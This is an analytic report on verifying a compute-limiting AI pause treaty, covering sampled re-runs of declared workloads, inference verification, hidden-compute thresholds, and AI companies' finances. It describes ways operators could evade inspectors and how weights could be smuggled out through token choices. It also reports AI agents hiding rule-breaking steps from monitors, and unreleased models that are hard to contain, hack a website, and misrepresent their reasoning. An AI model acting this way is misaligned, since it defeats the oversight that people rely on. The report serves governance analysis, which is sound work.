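Re-running every declared workload would take as many chips as the site has. Checking only a sample can work because a large violation requires many false declarations. If each entry in the record covers 128 H100s for one hour, it represents about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the speed the draft treaty assumes, so an operator would need roughly 2,200 false entries to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

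If inspectors re-run a share s of all entries, and k entries are false, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 0.1% and k = 2,200, the chance is 89%. The table gives the chance for other shares and run sizes.

| Share of entries re-run | Hidden run of 10²³ FLOP (220 false entries) | 10²⁴ FLOP (2,200) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 20% | Almost 100% |
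| 0.1% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At a site with 100,000 chips, re-running 0.1% of the work would keep only about 100 chips busy. Inspectors would re-run around 19 entries a day, so even if 1% of honest entries failed the test, false alarms would come only about once every five days. That is far easier to manage than the thousands of false alarms an hour that chip-level detectors might raise.

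The formula holds only if a re-run always exposes a false entry. If re-runs exposed only half of false entries, inspectors would have to re-run twice as many entries for the same confidence. They also have to be quick, because a site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

A mismatch wouldn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then re-running a larger sample from the suspicious part of the site. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. At the largest sites, they might have to do this before asking for an explanation.

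### Faked training records

An operator that had used chip-hours for something prohibited could try to account for them with a record of a permitted training run that never happened. For example, it could write a program that appears to train a model but copies in parameters prepared earlier and hidden in the data. Inspectors who re-ran the program would get exactly the declared result.

Another trick is to join the records of two different runs. Everything in the combined record is genuine except the join, which a random sample would probably miss. So inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, such as looking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

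They could also require the model to start from random parameters and see its data in a random order, neither of which the operator can choose. This defeats any fake that depends on carefully ordered data. A genuine checkpoint should also show signs of having memorised the examples the model saw most recently.

These defences have had only limited testing, and they are especially hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, which might work but would give inspectors another process to verify.

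Re-running even an honestly declared workload rarely gives exactly the same numbers. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult in systems tuned for speed, so it compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-running, but they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

*SciCheck* (2026) tested such checks on tiny models, with about 300,000 parameters. Re-running ten segments of a training run took at most 1.4 seconds. But inspectors must first do a complete training run of their own for comparison, so the whole check took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work as simply training the model again. Inspectors could perhaps do this for a few large approved runs, but not for every small one.

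### Why inference is awkward to re-run

During a pause, most of the declared work would probably be inference. An operator could claim to be answering users with a large model while using a smaller one, or could secretly switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100. Either would free chips for training, so inspectors would have to confirm which model produced the answers and at what precision.

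The first obstacle is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,001. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then be completely different.

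*DiFR* (2025) avoids this by checking the original answer instead of generating it again. The verifier runs the operator's prompt and answer through the declared model in a single forward pass and compares each token with what the model should have produced with the declared settings and random seed. The verifier then uses a statistical test to judge whether the differences are small enough to be rounding. This should also take much less chip time than generating the answer did, because the chip doesn't have to fetch all the parameters again for every token.

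However, a cheater can exploit any tolerance for small differences. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. Whenever several next tokens are plausible, the choice between them can carry a little hidden information. They worked out how much variation an honest server produces, tested their checks on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and found that strong protection adds very little cost. In a pause, the same method could presumably carry training updates out of a group of chips that was only supposed to send text.

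*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that statistical checks can limit this hidden channel but can't close it. Unexplained rounding also lets a cheating operator explain away mismatched results, and might let it alter its software to hide extra computation. The paper's method is therefore meant to reproduce the operator's results exactly, without slowing down the service.

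Baker and colleagues also expect that re-runs could match the original results exactly. The operator would record its random seeds and could use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum whatever order the numbers are added in. Inspectors would have to re-run whole batches of requests, because in some models one user's request can affect how the chip processes another's.

### Private data, secret models and military sites

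Inspectors can't re-run a conversation that nobody has kept. Some AI companies promise business customers that they won't store prompts, and a medical or legal service may have good reasons not to. The storage itself would be cheap, at roughly 0.01% of the cost of running the model. Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk to privacy:

- deleting the data after a few days if nothing looks wrong
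- letting large customers keep their own logs and hand them over when asked
- exempting small users, with occasional checks that they really are small
- having the verifier choose a sample from hashes alone, so that the operator only has to keep the conversations in the sample

The last option needs care, because an operator that learned immediately which requests were in the sample could treat those honestly and cheat on the others.

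The model is an even bigger secret than the prompts. In the trusted facilities that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the computers, so the operator can't rig the results. The operator controls the building, blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out, and limits how much information leaves, perhaps to a single yes or no. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly suggests neutral data centres that rival governments would build and guard together. Some recent chips can hide code and data from the machine's owner, but the board doubts that this protection would hold against every government.

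A computation is best repeated on the same kind of chip, but an American verifier may suspect that a Chinese chip has a hidden flaw, and vice versa. Imitating the chip in software could take around 10,000 times as much computing. The verifier would more likely ask the operator to adapt some of its code for a second kind of chip, then check that the results roughly agreed.

Military sites are the hardest case. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less access for foreigners there, but re-running workloads requires access that a military would refuse. Scher and Thiergart think AI code could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. A government might agree to keep classified records in its own country and have samples re-run in a neutral data centre. Inspectors could read the monitoring devices on site, under escort, as they do in nuclear plants.

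If a government refused even this, inspectors would have to rely on slow links and power meters, which don't require access to the code. Exempting military sites would be dangerous unless the exemption was tiny. A site with 1,000 unchecked H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, and one with more than 32 could do it within a year.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Once inspectors have confirmed the declared work, they have to decide how many chip-hours it should have taken. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a cloud company could use for each of its customers:

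total FLOP = top speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues, and this is where an operator can hide work. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s declares 3.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 16-bit inference in a day. The site has 2.4 million chip-hours available, and the inspectors think that good software reaches 40% of top speed:

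3.25 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour × 0.4) ≈ 2.28 million chip-hours

That leaves 120,000 chip-hours, or 5%, unexplained. But if the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the declared work takes only about 1.82 million chip-hours. The operator then has 24% of the site's chip-hours to spare, even though every declaration is true and every re-run matches.

The inspectors could cautiously assume 90% efficiency, but an honest operator that only managed 40% would then seem to be missing more than half of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, and watching for changes in the chips' power use that might reveal a secret improvement.

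Training creates a second gap because chips often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP that used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that found a way to skip the repeats could use the time for something else. It could also declare the same work twice, or pad its code with calculations that it never performs.

Inspectors can avoid these estimates for some chips. A chip that is off has no work to account for, and a chip behind a slow link can't contribute much to a larger run, however efficient its software is. In the longer term, a secure processor next to each chip could count that chip's operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that could also prove that certain operations didn't take place.

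### How small a leak matters

Accounting will never explain every last chip-hour, so the important question is how much an operator could do with the remainder. If the strictest limit that Kimpson and colleagues got from power measurements, 5.9% of capacity, held for a whole site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an operator could hide this much work:

5,900 × 990 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

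10²⁴ ÷ (5.8 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 171,000 seconds, or 2 days

A run the size of Grok 4's is 500 times as large and would take nearly three years. The next table shows the same calculation for other limits. Its last two columns show how many hidden chips it would take to reach the limit in a year, and how much of the site's capacity the inspectors would have to account for to rule out a faster run.

| Limit on a training run | Whole site | 5.9% of the site | Hidden chips that would need a year | Share inspectors must account for |
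|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 17 minutes | 5 hours | 3 | 99.997% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 2 days | 32 | 99.97% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours | 20 days | 320 | 99.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 6.5 months | 3,200 | 97% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 months | 2.7 years | 16,000 | 84% |

So a treaty's compute limit could determine whether the same inspection system is good enough or nearly useless. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could lose track of a tenth of the chips' work and still have more than a year and a half to notice a hidden run. With the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for all but 0.03% of it, and no published method comes close to that. The draft's limit on post-training is ten times lower still.

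The last row also understates the risk in a country with many large sites. Ten sites that each hid 5.9% of their capacity would have 59,000 hidden chips in total, enough to match Grok 4's run in a little over three months if they could train together efficiently. Slow links between sites would make that harder. If the links were fast, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained work across the whole country, and a rival operator renting from several cloud companies could split its work in the same way.

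### How soon the tools could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long it would take to design and introduce each tool. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Tool | Technical feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what every chip does | High | Under 1 year |
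| Adding up the chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor next to each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of these figures are low-confidence estimates that assume a political effort on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The estimate for adding up the chip-hours looks optimistic, because doing so partly depends on re-running the work, which could take up to five years.

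Other experts' estimates for verification features in the hardware vary even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. In March 2026, MIRI still described trusted computing facilities as a good target for research. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for secure processors of this kind in 2024, enough to buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each.

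The quickest tools to set up are whistleblower programmes and interviews, which Baker and colleagues think governments could start with little preparation. A large hidden run would need people to train the model and others to fake the records, and OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, which would be smaller still if AI systems wrote most of the code.

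If the limit were near the size of Grok 4's training run, governments might manage for a while with records, power meters and interviews. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require the slowest tools on the list to work almost perfectly. Baker and colleagues expect devices outside the chips to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because smaller and smaller amounts of hidden computation would matter as algorithms improved.

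## Whether running existing models would itself advance AI

Slow links, power meters and re-runs can help confirm that chips are running a model rather than training one, but this is useful only if running the model is safe. Scher and colleagues judged that the AIs of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They thought governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive checks, if a model could do catastrophic harm just by running or could automate much of AI development. They expected those checks to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

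That judgement is now more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since then.

### What models were doing for AI research by late 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, according to the company's essay *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, according to the same essay (cited in Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

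Favaro and Clark say that no model can yet design and build its own successor. The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of its research, because it can write eight times as much without learning eight times as much. It's more informative to give models a research problem and measure how well they do.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with AI agents, which are models that use software tools in a loop and react to the results. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to reduce one fault, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' scores, wrote up a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one H200, and received a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

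The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

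Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it a little. The agents also had a score to aim for, which much research lacks.

*TASTE*, a study by Baig, Joren and Benton from the same month, tested a skill that is harder to score. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Because the answer key is made up of expert opinions, a model could score badly by disagreeing with experts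 who were wrong.

Models therefore seem to be good at research with a clear target but poor at choosing what to research. This casts doubt on the August 2025 judgement, because much of the work of improving AI has a clear target, such as reaching a lower loss with the same number of FLOP.

### How inference could help a breakout

A government or company planning a breakout could use permitted models to look for better training algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Suppose AI agents doubled the pace of progress, so that the factor was nine:

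10²⁴ ÷ 9ᵗ = 10²², so t ≈ 2.1 years

After about two years, anyone could train that model without telling inspectors. The ban on research might not stop this, because it was designed with human researchers in mind. In his 2025 talk, Scher found it reassuring that there are few top AI researchers to keep track of, as long as people were doing the research. If AIs did most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using a model to develop AI, which he called a much harder problem.

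Agents could also write and debug the code for a large training run in advance, so that the run could start as soon as the chips were free. If algorithms had also improved, other countries could have very little warning. On 100,000 H100s, a threefold improvement in algorithms would cut a run like Grok 4's from just under four months to 39 days, and a tenfold improvement would cut it to 12 days. Existing models could also supply training data.

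Operators can also get better results from a model without changing it, by spending more computation on each answer. Fable 5 scored 48% on Baig and colleagues' test at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, although the other models didn't improve so consistently. Another way is to let the model try many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

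1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A cap on training does not limit how many times an existing model can attempt a problem. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Repeated attempts help only if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a computer-checked proof or a measured training speed.

The draft treaty is also unclear about whether it bans research into better ways to run a model. The 2025 text restricts better training methods, but its notes say the ban would also need to cover algorithms for inference. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, the web version of the research ban, includes improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". Under that wording, a company that found a cheaper way to run its chatbot might be breaking the treaty.

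### How far a training cap would hold this back

A limit on training restricts how new algorithms can be tested. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and nobody could legally check it at the scale of Grok 4, whose training run was 50,000 times as large as the biggest run the draft allows without approval. A team could begin a breakout with many promising ideas and not know which ones worked at full size. Poor research judgement would then do more harm, because the team couldn't try everything.

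But a cap wouldn't have stopped the work that Chen and colleagues' agents did. An H200 has the same top arithmetic speed as an H100, so half an hour of training takes at most

1,800 seconds × 990 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One of these experiments uses about 5,600 times less computation than the reporting threshold. All 150 or so attempts at one fault would come to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 3% of the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because one low enough to catch a single experiment would also catch the law firm's fine-tuning job in the earlier example, which used five times as much computation.

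The experiments don't need a monitored facility. The draft lets people keep a cluster of 16 H100s without registering it, and that cluster could do the training for all 150 attempts in about five hours. The agents could run separately in a monitored data centre that sold access to an approved model, where inspectors would see a paying customer receiving text.

Results from small models carry over to larger ones to some extent. Chen and colleagues' selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. That is far less than 50,000 times, and the agents were correcting faults. Such corrections may transfer more easily than a general gain in ability. The training cap therefore probably slows AI-assisted research considerably without stopping it.

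### The research people want

The experiment is also a good argument for keeping the models running, because ending the pause depends on alignment research, which agents could speed up at very little cost. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. In an earlier study, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of research by agents, including the cost of training models.

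Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do this job. They argue that early systems may not solve the hardest alignment problems, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that it would be hard to tell whether either kind was trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI was safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the work. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing faults with established tests. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by hiding a step that broke the rules.

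It would be hard to permit this research while banning capabilities research. The same five agents could work towards a higher programming score if someone gave them a different test, and the chips' activity would look much the same. A ban on using models for any AI research would also stop some safety work, and switching models off altogether would take them away from ordinary users, most of whom have no interest in training AI.

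### Models that the public has never used

Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than anything they have released. More than two dozen sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The sources are anonymous, but some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The studies of agents and research proposals mostly used models that were commercially available in mid-2026, so they probably understate what the companies can do internally.

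The draft treaty doesn't distinguish between released and unreleased models, so a model that finished training the day before the treaty took effect could run without restriction afterward. That would give developers a strong reason to complete as many large training runs as possible while governments were still negotiating.

Mills describes a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". During a pause, internal use could be more worrying than public use, because it would reserve the models for the people who know most about building AI.

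### Rules on which models may run

Governments could add several rules to a pause. They differ a lot in how much inspectors would need to know about users.

| Rule | What inspectors would need to see | Effect on privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of approved models | The model files, and a sample of prompts and answers | Moderate | People can still run downloaded models on small clusters |
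| No unreleased models | An inventory of every model a developer has trained | Small for users, large for developers | Copies are easy to hide |
| A limit on total inference | Chip-hours or power use | Very small | Ordinary users feel it long before it stops research |
| Checks on customers | Names, payments and amounts of use | Moderate | It misses the operator's own staff |
| Monitoring of requests | Some or all of what users write | Large | Banned research can look like ordinary programming |

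Inspectors could enforce a list of approved models by checking a sample of answers against the approved model files, as they would for other declared work. Someone would have to store the conversations for a while so that this check was possible. Inspectors would also have to detect whether an operator had added an adapter or changed the parameters.

Choosing the list's cut-off date is harder. Favaro and Clark report that the length of software task a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, while the best Claude model of a year earlier managed about an hour and a half. Setting the cut-off one year earlier would therefore have cut the task length by about seven-eighths. This might restore something close to the conditions of August 2025, but users would notice the loss immediately, and the treaty would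 lose some of its political appeal.

A list based on tests of ability would be more precise than a date, but much easier to dispute. Inspectors could test whether models speed up AI research and approve those that don't. However, Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, so a model might also do worse on a test than it could.

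Excluding unreleased models would rule out the most capable ones with little effect on the public, which doesn't have access to them anyway. Scientists would lose access to models that have produced important results in mathematics. If the rule allowed models released before some future date, companies might rush to release theirs, so a date that had already passed would be better. Inspectors would need training records and staff interviews to draw up an inventory of models, and could never be sure it was complete, because model files are easy to copy and hide.

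### Limits on use and checks on customers

A limit on total inference needs no access to anyone's conversations, but a small amount of computation goes a long way in research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. At 40 hours a week, they work 200,000 hours between them, which 1,200 copies of a model could match by running day and night. If each copy used a trillion parameters per token and wrote 100 tokens a second, together they would need

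1,200 × 100 × 2 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

That is about 240 H100s at top speed. Real chips are much less efficient at writing text, and agents spend a lot of computation on reading. If they needed 50 times as much, the total would be 12,000 chips, or 0.04% of a world stock of 30 million. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a good researcher's, but the world would have to give up nearly all its chatbots before a general limit made this many agents unaffordable. (A cap on each operator's speed would have the same problem unless it was very low.)

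Limits on individual customers would be better targeted. The operator would check its customers' identities, as banks do, and report the heaviest users to inspectors. But research agents don't cost enough to stand out. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the experiments. Many small businesses probably spend more than that on AI in a month, and a customer could divide the work among several accounts.

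Customer checks would be more useful for keeping whole groups out. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban people in countries outside the treaty from using its members' models over the internet. Operators would need to know where each customer was and whether it was reselling access, which would end anonymous use. The ban would also exclude people because of a decision their governments had made.

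None of this covers an AI company's own staff. For them, Scher suggests auditors inside the company, similar to the two inspectors American regulators place in each commercial nuclear power plant. The auditors could ask to see the projects agents were working on. They would learn a lot of trade secrets, but they wouldn't have to read customers' messages.

### Reading the requests

The remaining option is to check what people ask the models to do for signs of banned research. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor requests, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons, though it's unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. Measurements from outside the chip can't replace reading the text, because they probably look much the same whatever the conversation is about.

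A request about making a virus more infectious has few innocent explanations, but a request to make a training program use less memory could come from a team planning a breakout, a student, or a company developing drugs, whose research the draft expressly allows. Someone running a banned project could also split it into small programming tasks, none of which would look suspicious.

Even a very accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 are for banned research. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 9,000 requests correctly and about a million incorrectly. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Looking for patterns across a customer's requests would make the flags more accurate, but the operator would have to store more of what each customer wrote.

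Chen and colleagues' experiment illustrates close monitoring. One AI monitor read each agent's code before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of the method. This worked reasonably well because the researchers controlled the computers and could see everything the agents did. In a data centre run by a suspicious government, inspectors would first have to make sure every request reached the filter.

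Operators could reduce the intrusion by running the filter on site and showing inspectors only the flagged requests. Software would still be checking users' medical, legal and business conversations on behalf of a foreign power. A government could also add political topics to the filter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their agreement could be misused for authoritarian purposes, and they want checks to collect no more information than necessary. Checking for banned research would require far more information than checking for training does.

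The possibility that existing models could advance AI is a practical problem for the plan, because the draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Its main example of prohibited work is large-scale training, but it also bans some research outright. If inspectors decided that an approved model could do a useful amount of that research, a strict reading would require them either to monitor what people asked the model or to turn off the chips that ran it.

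## Whether permitted inference would pay for a rapid restart

Even if existing models are safe to run, running them earns money, and that money could help companies restart training quickly once a pause ends or collapses. The worry has four steps:

1. Customers go on paying for existing models throughout the pause.
2. The income lets AI companies keep their researchers and data centres.
3. Demand for answers gives chipmakers a reason to keep producing, so the world's stock of AI chips grows.
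4. When the pause ends, the companies load training software onto the chips and begin runs far larger than any they could have done before.

Switching the chips off would prevent the first step. But income from inference would also make a pause easier to tolerate, and would give companies something to lose if inspectors caught them cheating. Company accounts and chip sales provide decent evidence on some of this. We can mostly only guess what staff and lobbyists would do, since no industry has been through a comparable pause.

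### What a company would earn if it stopped training

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before it listed on the stock market. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which might suggest that nothing would be left to pay for a restart.

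But the loss didn't come from answering customers' questions. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations to charity.

Serving customers is very profitable. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), while revenue was $16.3 billion. That is a margin of 85%, the same figure Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

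Most of Anthropic's computing went to developing new models. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so serving customers accounted for at most 27% of that. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also puts the share for serving customers below a third. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the entire computing bill, so it probably covers all research spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between the two uses.

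The next table shows what Anthropic's third quarter might have looked like without the development work. It assumes the same 27% share and takes the figure of $9.9 billion for the quarter's computing from Sacra, which researches companies' finances.

| Billions of dollars, third quarter of 2026 | Actual | With no computing for new models |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2.7 | 2.7 |
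| Other computing, mostly for new models | 7.2 | 0 |
| All other costs | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.6 | 6.6 |

At that rate, Anthropic would make more than $26 billion a year. It couldn't save the full $7.2 billion a quarter immediately, because many of its contracts run for years. But about half of the quarter's computing bill was for short-term rentals, which it could let lapse.

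OpenAI's position in 2025 was much weaker. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on a financial statement that a journalist made public. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Even if all of the Microsoft payments were for computing, and stopping training had saved half of them, OpenAI would still have lost more than $12 billion. These figures are a year old, and Anthropic's finances changed a lot in a year, so OpenAI's may have too.

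### Bills that depend on growth

The $26 billion a year also leaves out what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the dates by which the payments fall due:

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
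|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose a pause froze Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level, which is $68 billion a year, and the company paid every bill on time. Leaving out computing and the donation charges, its other costs come to about $23 billion a year. In the first year it would be short by

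70 + 23 − 68 = $25 billion

and from October 2027 by about $71 billion a year. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion at the end of September in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would run out around the middle of 2029. Its share sale in November raised about $81 billion more, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, which would last roughly another year.

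Inference at today's prices could keep Anthropic in business for a few years, but on these terms the company wouldn't save money for a restart. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. But suppliers would probably renegotiate before letting such a large customer fail, and a treaty might cancel some contracts.

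The failure of an AI company would not remove the hardware. Cloud companies own many of the data centres that Anthropic uses, and they would still have the chips. The closest parallel in *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) is a financial crash. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would halt construction, fire workers and cut research, leaving some data centres without a use. Between 7,000 and 10,000 internet companies were founded around the time of the dot-com boom, and 4,800 of them were gone by mid-2003.

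Ramzanali wants the US government to turn data centres abandoned in a crash into a public cloud. During a pause, this would give some of the chips an owner with no commercial reason to resume training. But a crash is an imperfect guide to a pause. Investors stop funding AI in a crash because they doubt there is enough demand for it, whereas demand during a pause might exceed what the chips could supply.

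### What would happen to prices

These figures assume that prices stay the same. Based on the table above, Anthropic could cut its prices by 39% before its profit disappeared, if usage stayed the same. It could cut them by about 85% before it lost money on producing answers, but by then it would have no money left to pay researchers.

A pause could push down the price of inference. Companies can charge a lot for the best model, but if nobody can release a better one, customers have more time to find cheaper models that are good enough. Anyone with the chips can also serve an openly available model without having paid to train it.

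The extra supply of inference early in a pause would also tend to lower prices. If serving customers uses 27% of Anthropic's computing power, moving the rest to inference would let it serve 3.7 times as many requests. OpenAI could serve about twice as many, based on how it divided its computing power in 2025. Unless demand grew just as fast, companies would have many spare chips and good reason to undercut each other.

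Prices are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with the $5.4 billion increase in revenue. It's also unclear how much of this pressure would continue during a pause, because some of the cuts came with new models.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects Anthropic to make up for falling prices if use grows faster than prices fall, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That requires enough chips to handle the extra use. If governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing, demand might eventually catch up with supply, and prices would rise again. Much of the profit would then go to the chips' owners, and AI developers that rent chips would gain less.

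Inference might therefore make AI companies either rich or poor during a pause. Prices would probably fall early on, but how far would depend on how companies compete when models are frozen, which nobody has observed.

### Three years of chip sales

Money can only produce a larger restart if it buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the world has 30 million H100-equivalents when a pause begins, and that the total has also been growing 2.5-fold a year. It was then 12 million a year earlier, so chipmakers sold 18 million in the past year. After a three-year pause, ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would be:

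If sales keep growing: 30 × 2.5³ ≈ 469 million

If yearly sales stay flat: 30 + 3 × 18 = 84 million

If production stops: 30 million

The table also shows what this would mean for a developer that started with 100,000 H100-equivalents and kept the same share of the world's stock. The last row adds the effect of algorithms needing a third as much computation each year as the year before.

| | Sales keep growing | Sales stay flat | Production stops |
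|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock | 16-fold | 2.8-fold | None |
| Time to repeat Grok 4's run at half speed | 7.5 days | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Growth in effective computation if algorithms improve too | 420-fold | 76-fold | 27-fold |

The flat case uses average sales over the past year. If factories held the higher rate they had reached by the end of that year, the stock would grow about 3.7-fold instead.

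Running existing models on the original 30 million chips for three years doesn't add any chips to the stock, and heavy use might wear some out. The stock grows only if factories make new chips.

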